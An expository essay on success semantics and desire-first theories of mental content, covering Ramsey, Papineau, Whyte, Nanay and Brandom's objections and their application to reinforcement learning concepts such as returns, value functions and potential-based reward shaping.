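# Success semantics and desire-first theories of content, applied to reinforcement learners

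## Beliefs, desires and learning from reward: the background

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what makes a belief about one thing rather than another. According to the theory, a belief's truth condition (what must hold for it to be true) is the condition under which actions based on that belief and certain desires would satisfy those desires. Suppose someone wants a beer, believes there is one in the fridge, and walks to the fridge. The walk gets them a beer only if there is one in the fridge, which is roughly why the belief is about beer in the fridge. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), the philosopher David Papineau traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's work of 1927.

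Success semantics explains what beliefs are about in terms of desires, so it needs a separate account of what desires are for. A desire-first account tries to say what desires are for without mentioning what beliefs are about, before turning to beliefs. The best-known attempts appeal to a desire's history, meaning what the desire or the behaviour it prompted led to in the past. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error under a numerical reward, produces similar histories that engineers can inspect in detail. Whether the philosophical theory applies to such programs depends on how closely the two kinds of history match.

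### How a physical state can be about something

If physicalists are right, a person's belief that Lima is the capital of Peru is some arrangement of neurones. The person may be thousands of miles from Lima and may never have seen it. Papineau opens *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993) with this example and asks how an arrangement of neurones could be about anything outside the head. The content of a mental state is what the state is about. For a belief, this is how the belief represents things as being, and for a desire, it is what the desire is for.

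A condition can involve things outside one's head without representing anything. Papineau gives the examples of being married, solvent or popular. A belief differs from these conditions in that it can be wrong. The belief that today is sunny is false on a wet day, but it is still a belief about sunshine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that many philosophers regard this capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representation. A theory of content must therefore allow for error.

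Words get their content from the people who understand them, but thoughts can't get theirs in the same way. If a thought had content only because another thought interpreted it, that second thought would need an interpreter too, and so on without end. So some states must have content in their own right. Philosophers call this original intentionality, and many of them think it comes from consciousness. Papineau disagrees and tries to explain it by properties and relations that do not depend on consciousness.

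Papineau gives a counterexample to the obvious theory that a belief is about whatever causes it. A real ice-cream can cause you to believe that there is an ice-cream in front of you, but so can a plastic one or a hologram. If the belief were about whatever causes it, its content would be that there is a real ice-cream, a plastic one, a hologram or anything else that might fool you. A child who bites into the plastic one would then have made no mistake, which is absurd.

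This is usually called the disjunction problem, though Papineau calls it "disjunctivitis". In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat. Because a fox caused her belief, the theory includes foxes in the belief's truth condition, so her mistaken belief counts as true. A belief has too many causes, and the theory gives no way to choose among them.

Counting only the causes that operate in good conditions, with the animal close by and in daylight, does not settle which cause a belief is about unless we can say which conditions are good. Defining them as "those in which cats and only cats cause the belief" assumes that the belief is about cats. To avoid this problem, Papineau looks at a state's effects instead of its causes, asking what the state leads its owner to do and what would make that behaviour succeed, which is also the approach of success semantics.

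### Truth, satisfaction and direction of fit

A desire has a satisfaction condition, the outcome that must come about to satisfy it, but it is neither true nor false. If Nora wants tea and the cupboard is empty, she has made no error. Her desire's satisfaction condition is hard to state precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists four candidates: that she has a cup of tea soon, that she has one someday, that she drinks one soon, or that she drinks one someday. If only drinking it soon will do, "tea" is shorthand for "that I drink some tea in the near future". Even this may be too loose, since Nora could fairly protest that she had not got what she wanted if the tea turned out to be stale or poisoned. A theory that is meant to identify a creature's desires from its history has to choose between outcomes as similar as these.

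A belief and a desire can have the same content. If one person believes that it is raining in Lima and another wants it to be raining there, rain in Lima makes the belief true and satisfies the desire. The two states differ in their direction of fit, and the standard illustration comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes into it. The two lists may match word for word, but when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list and the shopper changes what is in the basket (*Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's.

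Philosophers disagree about what the image means without the lists. On one reading, beliefs ought to conform to the world, and the world ought to conform to desires. On another, causal reading, the world tends to cause true beliefs, and desires tend to cause a world that satisfies them. The causal reading is easier to apply to a machine, because one can check what causes what without first deciding where an "ought" could come from.

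However, it does not explain what a desire is for. Papineau shows that desires face a problem of too many results, just as beliefs face a problem of too many causes. Wanting an ice-cream leads to eating one, but also to having sticky fingers and less money. If a desire were for everything it brings about, people would want all the side effects of everything they do.

### Function as selected effect

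In biology, one of a trait's many effects can count as its function. A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping noise and adds a little to the body's weight, but its function is to pump. On the account most widely held among philosophers who use functions to explain content, pumping is the function because of the heart's history. Animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and bred, which is why there are hearts today, while the noise did nothing to keep hearts in existence. Pumping is the heart's selected effect, meaning the effect of past hearts that explains, through selection, why present hearts exist.

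On this account an organ can have a function and fail to perform it. A diseased heart that no longer pumps still has the function of pumping, because its ancestry has not changed. Success can even be rare. Papineau's example is sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg, though nearly all of them die without doing so. The account therefore allows for error, which the causal theory did not. If a desire has the function of producing one of its many results, the desire can be for that result even when it fails to come about.

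A trait's function may depend only on fairly recent selection. Penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs evolved for flight, but nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are malfunctioning wings. Some philosophers therefore define a trait's function only by the selection that has recently maintained it.

The main rival to the selected-effects account, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, leaves history out. On this account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the complex activity of the system being analysed. Defenders of selected effects object that Cummins's account cannot make proper sense of malfunction. Some of its supporters answer that biology does not need a naturalistic notion of malfunction. That reply may be adequate for biology, but it is less satisfactory for a theory of content, which has to explain how a state can misrepresent.

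The relevant kind of selection need not take generations. Papineau also counts individual learning, and mentions a pigeon that presses a bar to get food. The pigeon first hits the bar by accident, food follows, and it keeps pressing the bar because doing so brought food. If that is enough for a purpose, a creature can acquire purposes within its lifetime that its genes never gave it. Programs that learn from the results of their actions are at least candidates for acquiring purposes this way.

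### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each step t the learner receives a description of its situation, S_t, and takes an action, A_t. It then receives a single number, the reward R_{t+1}, together with the next situation, S_{t+1}, which depends partly on what it has just done. A run of the loop looks like this:

S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, …

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) explains the loop to philosophers using DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN's situations are the pixels on the screen, its actions are the moves a human player could make with the controls, and its reward comes from the game score.

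Butlin contrasts DQN with AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. AlexNet learns under supervision: after each picture it receives the correct label, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN receives only the change in score, not the correct move. That change may be zero even for a move that is vital to scoring later, and each move affects what DQN sees next. Butlin argues from this difference that reinforcement learners are agents and picture classifiers are not, because only reinforcement learners learn to do one thing for the sake of what it makes possible later.

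The reward is a number, and designers decide which events produce it. To teach a robot to walk, they might make the reward proportional to its forward movement. A robot in a maze might get −1 for every step until it escapes, and a chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The number is distinct from the event that triggers it, though people conflate the two when they say that such a system "gets rewarded for winning". A fault in the scoring program, for instance, can produce +1 for a lost game.

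A policy is a learner's acquired mapping from situations to actions. π(a|s) is the probability that a learner with policy π takes action a in situation s. The policy may be a simple table or a large neural network.

What the learner should maximise is not the next reward but the return, the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + … = Σ_{k=0}^{∞} γ^k R_{t+k+1}

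The return is the sum of all future rewards, with the next reward counted in full, the one after it multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ squared, and so on. The discount rate γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even when the rewards never stop, provided they do not grow without limit.

Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. The right door gives 0, then 0 again, then 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the right door has a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and is much the better choice. With γ = 0.2, its return is only 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, so the left door is better. The same rewards can therefore train opposite behaviour, depending on γ.

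The value of a situation is the return that a learner can expect from there on:

v_π(s) = E_π[G_t | S_t = s]

In words: the value of situation s under policy π is the average return that follows when the learner starts in s and acts on π from then on. A companion formula gives the value of taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards:

q_π(s, a) = E_π[G_t | S_t = s, A_t = a]

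With γ = 0.9, the spot just inside the right-hand door has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 for a robot that keeps walking, even though the next reward is 0. These formulas define the true values. A learner seldom knows them and has to estimate them from experience. People usually call this estimate the learner's value function. DQN learns an estimate of the second kind of value for each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

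The mathematics gives little support to reading positive rewards as pleasure and negative ones as pain, or even as good and bad. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant c to every reward raises the value of every situation by c/(1 − γ) without changing their ranking, so a learner whose rewards are all negative may behave exactly like one whose rewards are all positive. But if the task ends, the same change can reverse what the learner does. If 2 is added to every reward in the maze, a robot that used to lose a point for each step gains one instead, and does best by never leaving.

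Training a policy means running the loop many times and adjusting the policy so that actions which lead to higher returns become more likely. In a neural network, the adjustments are small changes to the numerical weights that determine its output. Engineers often stop training once performance is good enough and then use a frozen policy. The system still takes in situations and produces actions, but its weights no longer change, and it may receive no reward. Butlin holds that a system can still be an agent when it can no longer learn, because its past learning still explains what it does. Similarly, the selected-effect account explains a heart's function by what earlier hearts did.

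### From reward to desire

Some philosophers explain desire in terms of reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theory by Timothy Schroeder, who built on work by Fred Dretske, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Critics find it hard to accept that a creature unable to move or feel could, on this theory, want sunny days. A desire-first account faces a further difficulty, because Schroeder takes representations of sunny days for granted, while a theory of content has to explain what makes an inner state represent a sunny day.

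A reinforcement learner, however, comes with a record of which outcomes brought reward and how its behaviour changed as a result, and we can describe that record without attributing beliefs to the learner. Can rewarded outcomes play the role that objects of desire play in this theory of content?

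## Belief content as the condition for successful action

Frank Ramsey thought it possible to say that a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous when it avoids that kind after falling ill from eating one. The example comes from his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with the philosopher G. E. Moore. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous and wastes good food if they are not. On Ramsey's suggestion, this relation between the chicken's behaviour and the caterpillars makes the belief about poison. He was prepared to call any set of actions "for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition" a belief that p. Such a belief is true if the actions are useful.

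Ramsey offered this account only for beliefs like the chicken's. He was more interested in the beliefs that people express in words, which he treated differently. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the account to every belief. According to his principle, quoted in Nanay's *Success semantics* (2012), a belief's truth condition is what "guarantees the fulfilment" of any desire by the action that the belief and desire would together cause. Whyte thus replaces usefulness with the fulfilment of desires. A thirsty person who believes there is beer in the fridge goes to it, while a host with the same belief who wants to show a guest where the beer is points to it. Both actions succeed if there is beer in the fridge.

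Taken literally, "guarantees" allows truth conditions that are more specific than what is believed. If beer being in the fridge guarantees that these actions succeed, then so does beer being in the fridge on a Tuesday, but the belief isn't about Tuesdays. The truth condition must therefore also be necessary for success, as it was in Ramsey's version.

Papineau reaches much the same principle by looking at how we explain what people do. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation* he sets out two patterns of explanation. One explains behaviour:

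- X wants G.
- X believes that doing F will bring about G.
- So X does F.

The other explains how X gets a result:

- X wants G.
- X believes that some action open to X will bring about G.
- The belief is true.
- So X gets G.

In the explanation of behaviour, the belief and the desire are simply causes inside the head, and it makes no difference whether they are about anything outside it. X walks to the fridge whether or not there is beer in it. To explain why X ends up with a beer, we have to add that the belief is true. Papineau therefore takes the general principle that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them, and turns it into an account of truth conditions like Whyte's. (Like Whyte's principle, it takes the satisfaction of desires for granted.)

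### Beliefs at a distance from action

The explanation of results mentions only beliefs about what an action will bring about, but most beliefs, such as the belief that the shops close at six, are not of this kind. Papineau replies that people infer their beliefs about means from other beliefs. A woman who believes that the shops close at six, that it is half past five and that the walk takes ten minutes concludes that leaving now will get her some milk. If her starting beliefs are true and her reasoning is valid, her conclusion is true and the trip succeeds. The link between truth and success therefore extends to beliefs of every kind.

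But this woman acts on several beliefs at once, and the trip could fail if any of them is false, so a true belief about closing time doesn't guarantee success. Papineau can't add "provided that her other beliefs are true", because truth is what he is trying to explain. The philosopher Hugh Mellor suggested looking only at actions that depend on a single belief. Papineau objects that only beliefs about means can produce actions without other beliefs, and that the suggestion therefore leaves all other beliefs unexplained.

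His own solution is to fix the truth conditions of all of a person's beliefs together, much as one solves simultaneous equations. Nanay shows how this could isolate a single belief. Let T1 be the truth condition of the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard, and T2 to T5 the truth conditions of four other beliefs. Two actions based on the cookie belief might then give these equations:

- Action A1 succeeds if T1, T2 and T3 hold.
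- Action A2 succeeds if T1, T4 and T5 hold.

A1 might be fetching the cookies and A2 hiding them from a guest. Each action depends on different further beliefs, but both depend on the cookies being in the cupboard. With enough actions to compare, the truth condition of the cookie belief should be the only requirement they all share. The reply works only if the person uses the belief in enough different ways.

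False beliefs sometimes lead to success. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, gives the example of someone who catches the four o'clock train while believing that it leaves at five, because his watch is an hour fast. If success were enough for truth, his belief about the train would be true. Papineau answers that the theory is not about single occasions. A belief's truth condition has to guarantee success whenever anyone acts on a belief of that type, and a person with a working watch who thinks the train leaves at five will miss it. Whyte says something similar: a false belief may get lucky once, but only a true one can succeed in all the actions that might follow from it. This disposes of the objection, as far as luck is concerned. (Beliefs that evolution gave us because they help us even when false need a different answer.)

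People also act on beliefs they hold with less than full confidence. Someone who thinks it 70% likely that the last bus has gone may start walking home, but the truth of her beliefs does not guarantee that walking will get her home sooner. Papineau sets such decisions aside. He finds a belief's truth condition by looking at cases in which a person holds the belief fully and has no doubt about what to do, and he takes the belief to keep that truth condition when someone holds it less firmly. This reply is reasonable as long as people sometimes hold beliefs of that type fully, or would in other circumstances.

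People are unlikely to act on some beliefs, such as those about the distant past or the far reaches of the universe. Papineau points out that the theory concerns what would happen if someone acted on the belief. It does not imply that anyone will, or that usefulness is the only reason for wanting true beliefs. This reply does not help with the belief that no agents exist, or the belief that nothing I do will ever succeed. If either belief were true, no action based on it could succeed.

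For these cases Papineau turns to the concepts that make up people's beliefs. The concept of an agent also occurs in beliefs that can guide action, such as the belief that there is someone behind the door. We can work out what the concept stands for from its contribution to the success of those actions, and then what would make it true that there are no agents.

Papineau needs the same move for beliefs that are always true. Actions based on the belief that snow is white will succeed if and only if snow is white. But since snow is always white and grass is always green, they will also succeed if and only if grass is green, so we cannot tell from the whole belief which condition it is about. The concept of snow, however, also occurs in the belief that there is snow on the roof, which is often false, and there the colour of grass makes no difference to success. Papineau leaves until later in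 his book the question of whether any of this extends to moral or mathematical beliefs. It is not obvious how the truth of a moral belief could cause an action to succeed.

The hardest of these objections is that the theory's appeal to valid inference makes it circular. A woman in a hurry may start from true beliefs, reason badly and fail to get her milk. The theory must therefore say that a belief's truth condition guarantees the success of actions *validly* based on it. But an inference is valid if it preserves truth, so the definition of truth presupposes truth. One could instead define validity by rules for manipulating symbols, without mentioning truth. Papineau doubts that this would remove the circle, because we judge such rules by whether they preserve truth.

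Papineau prefers to appeal to biological purpose. Desires have the purpose of producing particular results, and beliefs have the purpose of prompting actions suited to particular circumstances. The mechanism of inference has the purpose of producing new beliefs from old ones, so that if the circumstances for the old beliefs obtain, those for the new beliefs must obtain too. Since these descriptions don't rely on the notions of truth or validity, Papineau can use them to define both together. A belief is true when the circumstances it is meant to suit obtain, and an inference is valid when it fulfils its purpose of preserving truth. Inference can have this purpose even though people often reason badly, just as hearts have the purpose of pumping even though they sometimes fail.

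This removes the circularity only for someone who accepts biological purposes and can say what they are. Papineau argues that a version of success semantics without them still needs an account of validity. The objection therefore remains serious for anyone who relies only on people's current dispositions, without asking what those dispositions are for.

### Obstacles that nobody thought of

All these replies assume that actions based on true beliefs succeed, provided that the agent reasons well. Robert Brandom denied this in a 1994 article, and Nanay and González de Prado Salas both discuss his argument.

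Premise 1: If success semantics is correct, an action cannot fail when all the beliefs behind it are true.

Premise 2: Actions sometimes fail because of obstacles about which the agent has no belief either way.

The third premise is that, to keep the guarantee, a defender must say the agent had another belief that the obstacle made false. The agent must have had either a separate belief about each possible obstacle or one belief covering all of them.

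Premise 4: There is no end to the possible obstacles, and nobody has a separate belief about each.

A single belief that there are no obstacles would amount to the belief that the action will succeed if the agent's other beliefs are true. Adding this belief makes it trivial that true beliefs guarantee success, because success then follows logically whatever the other beliefs are about.

Therefore, either the truth of an agent's beliefs does not guarantee success, or it guarantees success in a way that does not help us determine what those beliefs are about.

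Nanay illustrates premise 2 with a locked cupboard. A person may be right about which cupboard holds the cookies and where it is, but still fail to get them because they never considered that the door might be locked. González de Prado Salas imagines a flask with a hole in it. Someone who correctly believes that they poured water into the flask may still find nothing to drink.

Whyte accepts that there is a belief that covers everything. He says that anyone who acts has a "no-impediment belief", a belief that nothing physical stands in the way. If the cupboard is locked, this belief is false, so the failure is no longer a counterexample. Nanay replies with a dilemma. If a no-impediment belief is whatever belief we need to be motivated to act, we may not have one, because not believing that the door is locked is different from believing that it isn't. We also often try things that we think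 have only a fair chance of working, and being right about the chance does not guarantee success. If a no-impediment belief is instead whatever belief would, if true, complete the guarantee, Nanay argues that the theory is true by definition and empty, as Brandom said.

González de Prado Salas thinks it is too quick to call the principle empty. Each application may be trivial, but we could still learn something by comparing several, as in the equations for the cookies. He grants, for the sake of argument, that agents somehow represent the absence of every obstacle, and asks whether the comparison would then isolate the content of a single belief.

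His example is the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. Someone with this belief might put fresh pasta in the pot, which will fail if the pasta is rotten. They might also use the water to set a thermometer to 100°C, which can succeed even if the pasta is rotten, so we can discard the condition that the pasta is not rotten. Similarly, a lot of salt raises the boiling point and spoils the thermometer reading, but the pasta will still cook, so we can discard the condition that the water is not too salty.

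However, both actions would fail if the air pressure were very low, since water then boils at a much lower temperature, or if someone knocked over the pot. We could look for a third action that these obstacles don't affect, but all three may share another obstacle. However many actions we compare, we may still be left with boiling water together with the absence of various obstacles, whereas the belief is only about boiling water.

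The difficulty arises because an agent is disposed to do only a limited number of things with any given belief, so it remains even if we ignore the more fanciful obstacles a critic might invent. Ramsey's idea seemed most promising for animals and small children, but they may do very little with their beliefs, which leaves few actions to compare. Adults have the problem too. A person in the eleventh century could have beliefs about chairs without being able to imagine using one in the absence of gravity, so nothing that person was disposed to do would distinguish "this is a chair" from "this is a chair and there is gravity". We could add actions that the person might have performed in other circumstances, but the content we arrive at depends on which actions we add.

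Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel defend success semantics by suggesting that agents have implicit beliefs about obstacles. When I succeed in drinking from a flask, I am in a position to know that it had no hole, and in that sense I already believed it. This defence fails because, as González de Prado Salas objects, it gives agents such beliefs only when they succeed. If my flask is empty because it had a hole, I was in no position to know that it had none, so on this account I lacked the false belief needed to explain my failure.

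According to Simon Blackburn, a word or other representation refers to whatever typically helps to explain the success of actions based on it, when they do succeed. On this view true beliefs needn't guarantee success, so an unforeseen obstacle that makes an action fail is no counterexample. But a bird's success in catching an insect depends on the state of the atmosphere as well as on the insect's position. If all the actions that the bird bases on its representation need the same atmospheric conditions, Blackburn needs some reason to leave those conditions out of the representation's content. He might say that they don't belong in a good explanation of the catch. González de Prado Salas replies that what belongs in a good explanation depends on who is asking, since the air may be relevant to someone studying flight but not to someone studying hunting.

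### A theory for simpler states

Nanay thinks Brandom's objection is fatal to Whyte's theory and goes back to a theory closer to Ramsey's. He applies it only to what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately precede and guide an action. To pick up an apple, I have to represent where it is, how large it is and roughly how much it weighs, or I would not know where to reach, how far to open my hand or how hard to lift.

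Nanay argues from an experiment on throwing that these states are not beliefs. People put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, and at first they throw a basketball to the left of the basket. After some practice they hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and need more practice before they can throw accurately. During this last stage, they see the basket in the same place and their beliefs about its position do not change, but something that guides the arm does. Nanay concludes that it cannot be a belief.

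He also replaces the guarantee with a probability. If C is the correctness condition of a pragmatic representation, then the action it guides is more likely to succeed if C holds than if it doesn't:

P(success | C) > P(success | not C)

On Nanay's account, a correct representation must make the action more likely to succeed whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. This requirement is meant to solve the problem of several beliefs. It also removes the counterexample of an apple that explodes at a touch, since being right about where the apple is still makes success more likely. A representation that helps me grasp an apple also helps me reach for it, so Nanay counts only the largest action that the representation makes more likely to succeed, which here is the grasping.

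Nanay's version of success semantics is much narrower than earlier ones. In his example, Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant. The state that guides her hand represents the position and angle of a face, but not whose face it is. Nanay accepts this and leaves it to another theory to explain the content of her belief that the man is Archibald Leach.

González de Prado Salas argues that even the narrower theory picks out the wrong contents. He imagines a frog that represents a fly as being at a certain spot and shoots its tongue there. The shot is more likely to succeed if the fly is in the same hemisphere of the Earth as the frog than if it isn't, but the frog doesn't represent the fly as being in its hemisphere. Nearby spots are a problem too, because the tongue sometimes drifts. Suppose the fly is equally likely to be at any of 1,000 spots, and the frog catches it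 80% of the time if the fly is where the frog aims, 20% of the time if the fly is one spot to the right, and never otherwise. The chance of success is then 0.2 if the fly is at the spot to the right, and 0.8/999, or about 0.0008, if it is not. By Nanay's definition, the frog could be representing the fly as being at the spot to the right, where it isn't aiming.

This last result assumes that every spot is equally likely. If frogs usually see correctly, so that the fly is at the spot they aim for in 90% of shots, the chance of success when the fly is *not* at the spot to the right is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Success is then less likely when the fly is at the spot to the right, so Nanay could answer the objection, but only by relying on how often frogs are right.

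The vaguer conditions are harder to exclude, since a fly somewhere on the right of the frog's view still improves the odds of a shot to the right. Choosing the condition that raises the probability the most would exclude them, but it would also put all the absent obstacles back into the content, because a shot is more likely to succeed if the fly is at the right spot *and* there is no gust of wind or falling leaf than if the fly is merely at the right spot. Nanay could restrict the theory to normal circumstances. But if he could say what those are without mentioning content, he would not need the probabilities, because he could simply say that truth guarantees success in normal circumstances.

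Shojaeenejad (2017) combines the two approaches in *Success Semantics*. He starts from whole sets of beliefs, as Whyte does, and agrees with Nanay that their truth makes success more likely. This lets the theory cover ordinary beliefs again, but we still have to separate one belief's contribution from the rest, and the condition that makes success most likely still includes the absence of obstacles.

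The objection from unforeseen obstacles therefore stands, but it does not rule out a connection between success and content. González de Prado Salas allows that success conditions could give the content of beliefs about means, such as the belief that I can drink from this glass, because being right about that just is succeeding. They do not give the content of the belief that there is water in the glass. That requires a principled way to separate what a belief is about from everything else that has to go right for the action to succeed. The selection that produced a creature might provide one, because it depended on the conditions that were normal when the creature's ancestors succeeded. González de Prado Salas suspects that those normal conditions would include the same enabling conditions, but admits the question needs more careful discussion than he gives it.

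### Explaining success by true belief

Another worry about the theory would remain even if it assigned every belief the right content. We often explain why people succeed by saying that their beliefs were true. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1996 that theories like Ramsey's tie content too closely to success for such explanations to work. Suppose a belief's truth condition is just the condition under which actions based on it succeed. Then "she got her beer because her belief was true" seems to mean that she succeeded because the condition for her success was met, which is no explanation.

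Fisher replies in *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* that attributions of content do give us good explanations of success. He also argues that they can do this only if we accept a theory that links content to success, so on his view we need the link that Godfrey-Smith objects to.

A separate debate helps to show what such explanations might offer. Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, discusses philosophers who think "true" is only a convenient device for restating and generalising claims. Suppose a man gets his son a puppy because he believed, truly, that his neighbour was giving puppies away. These philosophers drop the word "true" and say he succeeded because he believed she was giving puppies away, and she was. Their critics think this leaves something out. Philip Kitcher points out that true beliefs about the neighbour would help the man in many other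 dealings with her. Michael Lynch adds that the original explanation leads us to expect that the man would also have succeeded in other circumstances if he had acted on a different true belief. Will Gamester imagines that the neighbour has no puppies, but a generous stranger will provide one if the man asks the neighbour. The man then succeeds by coincidence, and Gamester thinks an explanation should distinguish this case from the first.

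Wrenn believes the philosophers he defends can meet these criticisms by distinguishing the claim that a particular proposition is true from the claim that a person's belief state has some true content or other. The second claim is general enough to cover the man with the puppy and anyone else who succeeds by acting on a true belief.

These examples weaken Godfrey-Smith's worry, whoever is right about the word "true". Success semantics defines the content of a belief by all the actions to which it might lead, in combination with any desire, and not just by the one action we want to explain. If we say that a woman got her beer because her belief was true, we are saying that her success was no fluke, and that she would also have succeeded if she had wanted to show a guest where the beer was. That is informative even if truth is defined by success. The same kind of explanation is much less informative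 about Ramsey's chicken. If the chicken's belief only ever leads it to leave the caterpillars alone, then saying that this was useful because the belief was true adds nothing to saying that the caterpillars were poisonous.

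## Why the theory must fix desires first

Success semantics takes the satisfaction of desires for granted, and reversing its definition to explain satisfaction by truth would not settle the contents of beliefs or desires. The reversed definition would say that a desire's satisfaction condition is the outcome that actions based on the desire are sure to bring about if the beliefs behind them are true. This expresses the same principle as the definition of truth conditions, that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau compares using the two definitions together to solving "a single equation with two unknowns". The equation x + y = 10 rules out x = 3 with y = 9, but it allows endless other pairs. Similarly, the principle only limits which contents a person's beliefs and desires can have together. If one assignment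 of contents fits it, so does any other that exchanges what the person's concepts stand for in the same way in both beliefs and desires. Papineau refers to Robert Stalnaker's 1984 discussion of the problem.

### Food and water

Imagine an animal at a fork in a path, with food down one branch and water down the other. At any moment it is in one of two desire-like states, d1 or d2, and one of two belief-like states, b1 or b2. Together they send it left or right:

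| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | left | right |
| d2 | right | left |

On a natural reading, d1 is a desire for food and d2 is a desire for water. The belief b1 is that food is on the left and water on the right, and b2 is that they are the other way round. An animal in d1 and b1 wants food, thinks the food is on the left and goes left. If b1 is true, the animal finds food. This reading fits the other three combinations equally well.

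Swapping food and water throughout makes d1 a desire for water and b1 the belief that water is on the left and food on the right. An animal in d1 and b1 then wants water, thinks it is on the left and goes left, and if b1 is true it finds water. The other three combinations of desire and belief again work.

The two readings describe particular occasions differently. Suppose the food is on the left, and the animal, in d1 and b1, goes left and reaches it. On the natural reading it had a true belief and got what it wanted, but on the swapped reading it had a false belief and got the wrong thing. Both descriptions fit the principle, which only requires true beliefs to lead to success. An animal that wants food and knows where it is behaves just like one that wants water and has the two places mixed up.

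The desires and beliefs could also be about things other than food and water. If a pebble lies down one branch and a feather down the other, d1 could be a desire for the pebble and b1 the belief that the pebble is on the left. The table also does not show which states are the desires. We could read b1 and b2 as desires for food and water, and d1 and d2 as beliefs about where they are, and all four combinations would still make sense.

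One might prefer the natural reading because it makes the animal right more often. If b1 usually occurs when food is on the left, the swapped reading makes the animal wrong nearly all the time. But this preference adds a condition about when beliefs occur, which the principle does not contain. Stalnaker adds such a condition, about what an agent's state indicates about the world. So the circularity argument shows only that beliefs or desires need some independent explanation. One could explain beliefs first, by what normally causes them, and work out desires from there. But that would bring back the problem of the plastic ice-cream and abandon the idea that beliefs get their content from successful action. Anyone who keeps that idea has to start with desires. Whyte starts with what ends a desire and reinforces the behaviour that led to it, and Papineau with the results for which selection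 favoured the desire.

### Defining both by their causal roles

Functionalists, who identify mental states by their typical causes and effects, may reply that two things can be defined together. We can define a buyer as someone who pays a seller, and a seller as someone who hands goods to a buyer, because we can describe the whole exchange without using either word. Ramsey devised a general technique for this, which David Lewis later developed. We write down everything the theory holds about beliefs and desires, replace the two terms with variables, and define beliefs and desires as whatever fits the resulting description.

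This removes the circle but leaves the ambiguity. The theory would then describe two kinds of state, each with a condition attached. Together they cause behaviour that brings about one state's condition if the other's holds. The natural reading fits this description, but so do the swapped reading and the one about pebbles. A more detailed account of the animal's brain would not help, because all three readings apply to the same brain.

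Papineau thinks that beliefs and desires explain behaviour simply as causes, so a phrase such as "the belief that food is on the left" could be just a label for a causal role. If the content of a state is the set of possible worlds in which things are as the state represents them, we can predict what people will do from how the set for a desire relates to the set for a belief about means. A belief is true, or a desire satisfied, when the actual world belongs to its set, but the prediction doesn't depend on whether it does. Any other labels with the same structure would predict behaviour just as well.

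Suppose we also include what causes each state. If lack of food causes d1 and lack of water causes d2, while b1 and b2 depend on what the animal sees, we have a reason to count d1 and d2 as the desires. This isn't enough to show that d1 is a desire for food, because we can't always infer what a desire is for from what causes it, as when rain makes people want umbrellas.

### How far desires come first

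Papineau gives desires only a limited priority. On his account, beliefs have no results of their own, because what a belief leads to depends on the desire it combines with. The standard purpose of a belief is to help bring about what the accompanying desire is for, so selection favours beliefs indirectly, for their part in satisfying desires. Except in special cases, desires do not have the purpose of producing true beliefs.

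Papineau also insists that beliefs and desires depend on each other. A desire for food does nothing without beliefs to guide it, so it can fulfil its purpose only if beliefs fulfil theirs. He expects the two to develop together, each becoming a distinct kind of state only when the other does. He compares them to the heart and lungs. The lungs can't supply the body with oxygen unless the heart pumps blood, but we can say what the lungs are for without first saying what the heart is for.

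Desires therefore come first only in the order of explanation. We must be able to describe a desire's history without mentioning truth, but a creature need not have desires before it has beliefs. In the past, a desire for food may have led to food mainly when the accompanying beliefs were true, so their truth played a part in that history. But to say what the desire is for, we need only the fact that it led to food.

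### Rewards that train the same behaviour

A similar ambiguity affects the rewards of a reinforcement learner. Designers often add bonuses to speed up training, for example whenever a robot gets closer to its goal. A careless bonus can backfire, because the robot may learn to go round in circles to collect it again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that never changes which policies are best. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the learner moves from s to s', add to its reward

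γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. Over a whole run, these bonuses add up to

Σ_{t=0}^{∞} γ^t [γΦ(S_{t+1}) − Φ(S_t)] = −Φ(S_0)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The bonuses therefore change the return by the same amount whatever the learner does, and a policy that was best before is still best.

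In the earlier example, a robot chooses between a left door with a return of 1 and a right door with a return of 8.1, when γ is 0.9. Suppose the spot just inside the left door now has a potential of 20, and every other situation has a potential of 0. A robot that goes left receives 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 immediately, and −20 when it leaves that spot. Its return is still 19 − 0.9 × 20 = 1. The immediate reward makes the left door look much better, but the robot still does best to go right.

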